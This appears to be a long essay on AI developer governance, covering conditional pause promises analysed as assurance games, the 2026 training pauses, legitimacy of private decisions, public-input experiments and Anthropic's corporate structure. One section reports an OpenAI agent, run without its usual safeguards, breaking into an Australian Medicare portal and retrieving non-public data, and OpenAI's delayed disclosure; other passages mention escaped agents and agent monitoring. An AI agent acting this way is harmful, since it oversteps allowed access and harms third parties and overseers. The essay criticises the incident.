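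OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also say publicly that it is lowering them and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it.

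The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, but they could still allow safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, and a reckless developer releases a dangerous system at level 2. OpenAI could drop from 10 to 3 and still be more protective than that developer. Another developer with the same clause could then compare itself with OpenAI and drop to 4. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and each small reduction might seem harmless, as in the example of the bandits' beans.

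In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is ahead and to help it instead. If two developers both made this promise and trusted each other, the one behind would stop and the race would end. But if each thinks it is the more careful of the two, neither will have to stop.

| Situation | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is clearly ahead | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Keep full safeguards | No promise |
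| Rivals are close, and all are demonstrably careful | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary | Keep full safeguards | Stop and help, if one of them is about to build AGI first |
| A careless rival is close | No promise to delay | May lower safeguards, but not to the rival's level | No promise |

The promises are weakest in the last row, which is also the situation that most worries the people who wrote them.

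### Two firms with conditional promises

Suppose two firms each promise to pause whenever they are clearly ahead. In a close race neither is clearly ahead, so both can continue without breaking the promise. When one firm is clearly ahead, pausing shrinks its lead. A firm that is nine months ahead, and regards three months as the smallest clear lead, can pause for six months before the promise no longer binds it. These promises therefore produce the longest pauses when competition is weakest.

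Now suppose each firm promises to pause if the other does. Both firms keep their promises if they both pause, but also if they both continue, because neither firm's condition for pausing is met. A firm breaks its promise only if it continues after the other has paused. Either firm could therefore bring about a joint pause by going first, but only if it trusts the other to follow.

How much trust this requires depends on what the firms want. Let pausing together be worth 3 to each firm, continuing together 1, and pausing alone 0. Suppose that continuing alone is worth 2, because a firm that wins the race without any precautions may not enjoy its victory for long. If *p* is the chance that the other firm pauses, then pausing is better when:

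3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is more than one-half. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game because each firm wants to pause if it is confident enough that the other will pause too.

If continuing alone is worth 4, because the winner takes the whole market, the right-hand side becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always 1 more than 3*p*. Each firm then does better by continuing, whatever it expects the other to do, so a firm that cares only about these payoffs will break its promise to pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the position of AI developers.

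An assurance agreement, in which each party commits on the condition that certain others do too, can help in both situations. For example, three developers could each promise to stop training larger models on 1 March, provided that the other two have signed by 1 February. A developer loses nothing by signing if the others refuse. Once all three have signed, they can't all continue without breaking their word, as they could if each had separately promised to stop only if the others did. Nobody has to go first because they all stop on the same date, and inspections can give each developer more confidence that the others have stopped.

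In the prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs a penalty. A penalty of 2 for continuing while the others pause reduces a firm's payoff from 4 to 2, which makes the game an assurance game again.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors sets no common date and names no parties, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence about competitors is strong enough. It also needs such evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of providing it, all five would do so only about one time in three. A formal agreement would avoid some of these problems, but it would not restrain developers who stayed out of it. Competition law also often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support",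 as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can slow some of its work alone, although Axios reports that AI leaders increasingly agree that the industry may need to slow down but that no company can do so by itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI did not make either decision depend on what its rivals did. It also accepted a continuing demand on its computing power, since its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the monitored models use to run.

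Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By November, OpenAI had also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks, and delay a product for longer, without ruining itself, but not that it could survive stopping for a year. Both companies paused only part of their work, and since they did so at around the same time, neither gave the other much of an advantage. They also had selfish reasons to be careful, because another escaped agent could have led to lawsuits or new laws. Still, a developer that refuses even a short pause can no longer say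 that competition makes one impossible.

In late July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that a day later the letter had 1,224 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

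The letter asks for the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, not for a slowdown. The letter is some evidence that the developers are in an assurance game, since so many of their own staff say they would welcome a joint arrangement. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it is willing to pause.

Amodei went further in September, saying "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that developers give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook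 India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk didn't commit xAI to anything.

Altman's reply is the best evidence that one developer's promise can draw a matching one from a rival. But it concerns the least demanding of the three steps, and letting evaluators observe AI development doesn't slow it down. A sceptic could also note that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that the essay was marketing for that sale. That might explain why Amodei published it in September, but it doesn't affect whether a joint slowdown is a good idea.

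Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right that companies can hold back on their own when they need to, Meta can't blame its competitors when it fails to hold back.

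Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The Chinese objection is partly self-interested, but it has some basis, because Amodei wants tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. A country has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind, and each side can then cite the other's refusal as its reason to continue.

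### What a developer still owes

If a developer is right that stopping alone would make things worse, it may do only what is necessary to prevent that. It still has to take every precaution it can while remaining able to compete. If it needs to stay near the front to influence its rivals, it has a reason to keep up with them but not to pull further ahead. If it is six months ahead, it can spend some of those months on safety.

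The developer also has to disclose how dangerous it thinks its own systems are. A developer that says it would stop if others did is in effect inviting them to stop too, and they can't respond to an invitation they don't know about. Voters also can't ask for a law to address a danger that the company keeps secret. Anthropic has made the most detailed promise of this kind. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own systems add relatively little, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, how that comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the risk is high enough for these duties to apply.

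Someone who makes a conditional promise should try to bring the condition about, or at least not prevent it. A man who promises to repay a debt when he sells his house can't turn away every buyer and then claim he owes nothing. American contract law has a similar rule, the prevention doctrine, under which a party that causes a condition to fail generally can't rely on that failure. So a developer that would pause if its rivals did has to seek an agreement with them. It could do this most convincingly by publishing the terms it would sign, including what it would stop, when, and which other companies would have to join.

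For the same reason, a developer must not lobby against rules that would bind everyone. A law that makes all developers pause under the same conditions removes the problem of competitors who do not hold back, so a company that fights such a law helps preserve its own excuse. It may oppose a badly written bill, but it should say what it would accept instead. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation, which he intends as a minimum. According to thezvi, Amodei also opposes broad preemption, meaning a national law that would stop American states from setting stricter rules of their own.

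Supporting regulation can also be self-serving, since a large developer may welcome a licence fee that it can easily afford but a new competitor can't. Its support is more credible if the rule would also slow its own next model.

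## Deciding who should make the decisions

When OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, it alone decided when to stop and when to restart. Even if it chose well both times, it was deciding for people outside the company, who bore the risk. They could still object that it had no right to decide for them, just as you could object if a stranger invested your savings without permission and made you richer.

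### Where a right to decide could come from

Consent is the most familiar source of authority. A surgeon may operate because the patient has agreed. People who subscribe to an AI system agree to its terms, but only for themselves, so their consent can't cover a risk to their neighbours. John Locke thought people tacitly consent to a government by using its roads and staying in its territory. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by failing to jump into the sea. Similarly, someone who keeps using the internet after AI agents arrive on it hasn't thereby consented to their presence.

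An elected government can authorise a company to do something dangerous without asking each citizen. Legislatures have set up licensing systems for nuclear power stations, for example, and a licence is valid even though some citizens voted for the losing side. If an AI developer had a similar licence, its right to take a risk would rest on more than its own claim. But one country's parliament can't give permission on behalf of people elsewhere, and failing to pass a law doesn't count as permission.

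In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin considered who should get a vote. A vote can't settle this, because someone must first decide who can vote in it. Goodin argued for including everyone whose interests a decision might affect. Almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so he concluded that in principle nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impossible, he suggested, groups could have less power to affect outsiders, or could compensate them.

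Nozick gave a counterexample to this all-affected principle. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Some decisions belong to one person even though they affect others. A developer could claim this about the design of its app, but hardly about a risk of killing everyone. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On that view, subscribers might have most of the say over a product's features, while everyone would have a say over the risk of extinction.

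In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that someone has legitimate authority over you if you are more likely to do what you already have reason to do by following their instructions than by following your own judgement. A pharmacist passes this test when she tells you how many tablets to take. A developer might pass it when it tells a hospital not to use its model to calculate doses. But when a developer launches a dangerous system, it isn't giving the people it endangers any instructions. And even if it judges the danger better than they do, a regulator with the same information and no financial interest in the company may judge it better still.

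Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people in many countries even though no world electorate votes for them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they argued that such a body can have the right to rule if democratic states continue to consent to it, it respects basic human rights, it does more good than any feasible alternative, and it does roughly what it claims to do. They argued that it must also give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these conditions, and let them dispute the terms on which it is held accountable.

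This standard is practical for a developer, which could start publishing the necessary information immediately. The consent of democratic states is harder to get, because OpenAI's founders created it without the kind of treaty between governments that created the World Trade Organization.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about private power exercised through AI: what people use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse detailed questions about viruses. Even if the purpose is excellent and the company applies the rule consistently and corrects its mistakes quickly, a biologist whose work has stopped can still ask why this company should decide what she may learn. Lazar argues that whoever holds such power owes the public an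 explanation good enough for a reasonable person to judge whether it is legitimate. Providing that explanation doesn't in itself give the developer the right to decide.

### Why users and trust are not enough

Social media companies attracted billions of users and made it much easier for people to publish what they think, but many people still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) takes this as evidence that running a useful service doesn't give a company authority. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which works rather like a court, to review its decisions about what people may post. Abiri thinks such a board can make Meta's use of its power less arbitrary but can't show why Meta should have that power.

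Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that the public regards power as rightful. A company could achieve that through good advertising without gaining any right to decide for others. Even if the public's trust is deserved, the company still needs permission, just as a doctor needs consent to operate on patients who trust her.

The number of users is even weaker evidence. A developer with a billion users has no agreement with the other seven billion people in the world, and some of its users may have had little choice, such as an office worker whose manager told her to use ChatGPT.

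### A checklist for fair decisions

Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied a similar problem in American health care. Private insurers decide which treatments to pay for, patients' lives can depend on these decisions, and reasonable people disagree about who should come first. No theory of justice is precise enough to settle every case. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), Daniels and Sabin therefore set out four conditions for a process that people could accept as fair even when a decision goes against them.

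| Condition | What it requires | What to ask a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The people affected can find out about the decision and the reasons for it | Who knew, and when? |
| Relevant reasons | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant, even if they would weigh them differently | Would the people at risk accept this as a reason? |
| Appeal | People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker revises it in light of new evidence or arguments | How could an outsider have changed the decision? |
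| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions | What would have happened if the company had ignored them? |

The conditions suit AI developers well because they, too, are private companies making decisions that strangers have to live with. The conditions are also easy to apply to a specific decision, such as when to tell someone that an AI agent has broken into their computers.

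### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another government agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

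OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past tests and training runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. So OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the victim. The decision to wait does badly on all four conditions.

The decision failed on publicity, because nobody outside the company seems to have known about it while it mattered. By 18 September, an adviser to the responsible minister had cited news reports that OpenAI would publicly disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August.

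OpenAI's reason for waiting can't justify a month of silence. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Checking the facts matters, since a false alarm wastes people's time, but Services Australia could have acted on much less information. It took the portal offline on 15 September, the day its staff confirmed the weakness. Kwon also said that OpenAI's staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This explains the choice of inbox, but the Australian public wouldn't have accepted it as a reason.

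Services Australia could not appeal a decision it didn't know about. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has since changed its practice and says it will now notify victims even before it fully understands what happened. It told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. This is an improvement, but it came after the prime minister complained to Sam Altman, not through any appeal process at OpenAI.

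There was also no enforcement. Companies could choose whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans a regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says that the government should "consider" it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting.

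The Australian government doesn't pass the checklist easily either. Nobody told the prime minister's office until nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". Keeping quiet until a weakness is fixed can be sensible, but the portal had been offline for three days by then. The government has also published the review's recommendations without its findings.

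Even if OpenAI had met all four conditions in handling the breach, it would not have had the right to cause one. The more important decision was to let an agent without the usual safeguards onto the open internet, and OpenAI made it without asking anyone in Australia.

### Experiments with public input

Developers have tried asking the public about some of their decisions. Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a written list of principles for how they should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals online. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained one small model on it and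 another on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions overlapped by about half.

The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well at language and maths as the other model, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. This suggests public input needn't make a model worse. But the public had little power in the experiment. Anthropic's staff and their partners chose the question, removed some statements and decided how to turn the rest into principles. The research did later lead Anthropic to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models.

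The same year, OpenAI instead paid other people to design the methods. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. One team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to people in difficult situations, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants described the values they thought should guide the answer and judged which were wiser. Afterwards, 89% felt the process had represented them well. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not be binding.

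In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey that asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects. It compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly matched. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided which changes to accept and revised some parts of the document. Anthropic relied less on the general public for the new constitution it published in January 2026. Its own staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts.

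*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes people accept decisions they dislike, using a randomised experiment with 181 online workers on workplace questions such as the minimum wage. Some participants talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and some explored a display of other people's views, with recordings of the experiences behind them. Every participant saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, and they trusted and understood other participants more, though they weren't consistently more willing to engage with them.

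This is encouraging for anyone who has the right to make a decision and wants those who lose out to accept it. But a developer could use the same display to make people content with a decision it had no right to make.

The developers' exercises were mostly about how a chatbot should behave. Neither company asked participants to decide how fast AI should advance, what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. A developer most needs someone else's authority for these decisions, because they affect the safety even of people who never use its products.

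### Four things called democratisation

Companies often say that they are democratising AI when they mean that more people can use it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish this meaning from three others. A free chatbot democratises use. Letting more people build and modify models democratises development, as when over 1,000 volunteers created BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A windfall clause would democratise profits. Democratising governance means giving the people affected more influence over decisions about use, development and profits.

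Democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance can conflict. An AI tool for discovering medicines can also be used to discover poisons, and relatively few people need to use it, so the public might reasonably vote to restrict access. Such a vote would democratise governance but limit use. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence in such a case, because sharing use, development or profits is good only if it fits the interests and values of the people affected. By this standard, Altman's goal of putting AI into as many hands as possible would distribute AI widely but would need some further process to make it democratic.

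Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, defended the company's decision to release its image generator for anyone to download by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But as Seger and colleagues point out, he didn't say who should make such decisions. The company that made this one was also unelected, and it couldn't take the model back if the public disagreed.

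Some forms of participation also give more authority than others. Seger and colleagues note that volunteers for a consultation choose themselves, so their conclusions have only a weak claim to represent anyone else. They prefer assemblies whose members are selected by lot to match the population and hear from experts before deciding. Companies can afford such assemblies. Those that meet in person can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Fulay and colleagues, while OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour.

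The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such assemblies the final word would require everyone who wasn't selected to defer blindly to those who were. In a global assembly of 1,000, each member would stand in for about eight million strangers. It is therefore better for an assembly to advise an elected parliament than to replace it. But an assembly convened by a developer would still be better than the developer's board deciding alone, if the company promised in advance to follow the assembly's advice or explain publicly why not.

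### The case against letting the public decide

Voters might make a choice about AI that leads to human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's own theory to argue that this risk is a reason not to insist on democracy. Rawls tested principles of justice by imagining people who have to agree on them without knowing their own place in society, including their wealth, talents and religion. He called this the original position, and he thought these people would demand equal political liberty, which includes an equal vote for everyone.

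The people in the original position also don't know which generation they belong to, so they have to choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Porter and Gibbons infer that these people would care greatly about existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover, such as permanent worldwide oppression. The philosopher Toby Ord puts this risk at about 1 in 6 over the next century. Even if it were a tenth of that, nobody in the original position would want principles that made it harder to reduce.

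Porter and Gibbons then list the weaknesses of democracies. Voters have little reason to study complicated subjects, because one vote almost never changes the result. They can hold irrational beliefs with little harm to themselves. Politicians who need to win the next election prefer benefits that voters can see soon. Other systems might do better, such as ones that give more power to well-informed citizens or choose legislators by lot. Nobody knows which would work best, so Porter and Gibbons think that the people in the original position have reason to permit experiments rather than make democracy a requirement of justice.

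A common reply is that crowds can be wise even when individuals aren't. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 49% chance, the majority of 10,001 will be right about 2% of the time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters have even a 50% chance of being right on many important questions, including existential risk, and they add that such questions are rarely on the ballot.

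Porter and Gibbons claim only that existential risk is a significant reason against requiring democracy, one that other reasons might outweigh. Rawls's main argument on the other side is that equal political rights support people's self-respect by publicly confirming that everyone counts equally. Porter and Gibbons believe this argument fails but don't try to refute it in the paper. One danger of their experiments is that people who lose their votes can't vote to end them. Nobody can compare how well different systems prevent extinction by waiting to see which ones fail, so supporters of a failing experiment could always say it needed more time.

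In any case, the argument gives a developer very little support. Porter and Gibbons write about states, and they rule out autocratic governments. Any system they would permit must meet all of Rawls's other requirements, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. A company's board is not such a system. It may know more than voters do, but competition also gives a developer reasons to think in the short term. Porter and Gibbons suggest choosing legislators by lot as one possible improvement, which is closer to a citizens' assembly than to leaving the decision to the company.

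Developers can accept democracy and still claim authority based on expertise, since their engineers know far more about AI than most citizens or members of parliament. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies to arguments like this that being right doesn't make someone the boss. An engineer can estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape from a test, but she can't determine from her technical knowledge alone how large a chance of escape other people should have to accept. Seger and colleagues include acceptable levels of risk among the questions that need public discussion. Experts should inform that discussion, because the public would decide badly if it ignored them.

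The need for speed is a better argument for leaving some decisions to the company. When an agent escapes, someone has to stop it within minutes, and the news took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, which gives little confidence that governments would act in time. But the public can decide in advance who may act in an emergency, just as the law lets firefighters break down a door. Training a new frontier model takes much longer than stopping an agent, so a developer has time to ask whether the public accepts the risk.

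Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because a full account of how an agent broke into a portal would help criminals do the same. Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition doesn't require that much detail. OpenAI could have told Services Australia privately in August, and told everyone else once the weakness was fixed. For secrets that last longer, parliaments already have committees that question intelligence agencies in private. A developer's commercial secrets deserve less protection, since people at risk don't have to accept a company's wish to stay ahead of its rivals as a reason for secrecy.

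### Public buy-in for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The requirement for public buy-in is the more unusual condition, because it means that scientists could not lift the ban alone, even if they all agreed the technology was safe.

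The statement doesn't say how to measure buy-in, or whose buy-in counts. Majorities in the United States and China might approve while majorities in India and Nigeria refused. Goodin's principle would include the people of all four countries, since a failure could kill people in every country. The wording would also let a developer produce buy-in by advertising. A vote in elected parliaments, after public assemblies had heard the evidence, would be harder to manufacture than a favorable poll.

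Someone with a fatal illness could object that the signatories are also deciding for others, because a ban might deprive her of a cure. This objection has some force, especially if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine. But a later vote can lift a ban, whereas a developer that launches superintelligence may take away everyone else's chance to decide. This is a reason to require developers to seek permission first, but not to delay the vote indefinitely.

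The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and "proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with, so the 64% may be a little high. But Gallup found similar caution that year, when 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

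In a newer Australian survey, conducted by JWS Research in August 2026, 44% of people saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity and 28% were conflicted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The survey took place before Australians learned about the Medicare breach, so the breach can't explain the result.

These polls are good evidence that many people want AI companies to be more careful, but they don't show whom people would trust to decide instead. Someone who wants strict rules may distrust her own government as much as OpenAI. The people polled also answered without hearing evidence or arguments from either side, and some would probably change their minds if they did. Still, the results make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has agreed to the current pace.

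## Making the commitments binding and checking that they are kept

A developer that promises to let the public decide can later withdraw the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its 2023 pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anyone drafting or judging a commitment can ask five questions to look for such weaknesses.

1. Is the duty specific? A reader should be able to describe something the company could do that would break the promise.
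2. Who decides that its trigger has been met? If a promise applies only to "dangerous" models, whoever decides which models are dangerous controls the promise.
3. Who can change it, and how quickly?
4. Who can enforce it? This means someone with the legal standing to go to court, or some other power to make the company comply, and a reason to use it.
5. Who outside can check? An enforcer can't act on a breach that nobody outside the company knows about.

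One weak term can undermine an otherwise firm commitment. If a company promises to give a named charity exactly a million shares on 1 June, but may cancel at any time before then, the charity has very little assurance that it will receive them.

### Public benefit corporations

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh investors' interests, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company didn't think this was enough, because the form allows directors to weigh the public's interests against profit but leaves them directly accountable only to stockholders.

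Only stockholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. Hugging Face was affected by OpenAI's conduct when the agents broke in, but it couldn't have used this law against OpenAI's directors unless it owned enough OpenAI stock. In a private company, the threshold is 2% of the shares, which for Anthropic in May 2026 were worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, it is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and several stockholders can pool their holdings. At the price of $87.64 on 23 November, $2 million buys about 23,000 Anthropic shares. The share sale that exposed Anthropic to stock market pressure therefore also made it possible for a charity, or a few worried employees, to sue its directors.

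They would probably lose. A director is protected if she informed herself, had no personal interest in the decision, and didn't choose something that no sensible person would approve. The law sets no weights for the three interests, so a board that used a tenth of its computing power on safety and one that used half could both say they had balanced them. The law also requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. Willison notes that public benefit corporations don't have to file yearly public documents, as American non-profits do. A listed company has to publish much more, but mostly about things that matter to investors.

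This form is much better at permitting good conduct than at requiring it. It protects a director who turns down a profitable but dangerous product from stockholders who wanted the money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic has also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. That warning makes it harder for investors to complain later. Because the form offers this protection, Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* is too harsh in calling AI companies' use of it "ethics-washing".

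### Anthropic's Trust and the people who can overrule it

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make its directors answer to someone other than investors. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its power over a majority of the board comes from a single "Class T" share, which pays nothing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to replace enough directors and rely on the new ones to do it.

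According to Anthropic's revised prospectus of November 2026, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through one "Class F" share, held by a company they own. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly 9% of the company.

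The Trust's power is less secure than it looks. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust. The designers had included a "kill switch", as EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* calls it, that let a large enough majority of investors fire the trustees. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust in the structure Anthropic took to the stock market. Non-founder employees vote on such special matters through "Class E" shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

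Giving more votes to staff who have pledged more stock is clever because they have less personal wealth at stake, but they may still want the share price to rise so that their charities get more. And if the trustees tried to stop a product that the founders believed in, the power to overrule them would lie with the people who built it. The Trust is therefore a better safeguard against outside investors than against a mistake that Anthropic's own people share.

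This will change when most of the founders have left and the Class F share expires. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace it all at once. Even if someone with no interest in the mission acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but thinks its members look better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

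Because the Trust chooses most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of arrangements like the Trust worry that the trustees will do too little, because they depend on the company for information and gain nothing by opposing it. The governance paper that EIN Presswire summarises argues that they may also do too much.

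The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give a group of independent directors, who chose their own successors, the power to override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they wanted.

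OpenAI's non-profit board had a similar experience when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. It had the legal power to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

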